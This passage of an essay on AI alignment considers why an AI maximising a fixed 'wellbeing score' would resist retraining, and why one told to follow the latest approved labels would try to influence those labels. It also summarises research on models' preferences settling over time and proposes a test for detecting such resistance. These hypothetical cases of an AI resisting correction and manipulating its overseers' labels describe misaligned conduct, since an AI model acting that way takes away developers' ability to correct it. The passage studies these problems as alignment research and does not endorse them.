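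An AI might also resist an update to its wellbeing score. Suppose its final objective is the old score, added up over the coming decades, and it expects a total of 100 if it carries on but 80 if developers retrain it to pursue a new score. It would reject the update, however good the new labels are, because it judges plans by its current objective. An AI that uses the score only as a filter doesn't have this reason to protect it.

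Developers could instead tell the AI to maximise whatever the latest approved labels imply. That would remove its reason to defend the old score but give it a reason to influence the next set of labels, as in Bob's case. A safer objective would reward the AI only for its current task and leave it indifferent to which score comes next, although nobody can be sure that training has produced exactly that attitude.

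*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that updates will become harder for a different reason. It proposes that models' preferences will settle as the models become more capable and more aware of their situation, and that reversing a settled preference will increasingly damage their other abilities. For each prediction, the paper describes a test that could disprove it.

Some resistance to change is useful. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that a model trained on good behaviour was harder to push into giving bad medical advice, and Laukkonen and colleagues want models stable enough to withstand manipulation. But the same stability could make sincere corrections harder. A developer can check for this by making a small, deliberate change to the score soon after deployment and seeing whether the AI's behaviour changes to match. Finding a problem then is much better than finding it after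 twenty years, when the old score may have shaped the people who would have to notice it.
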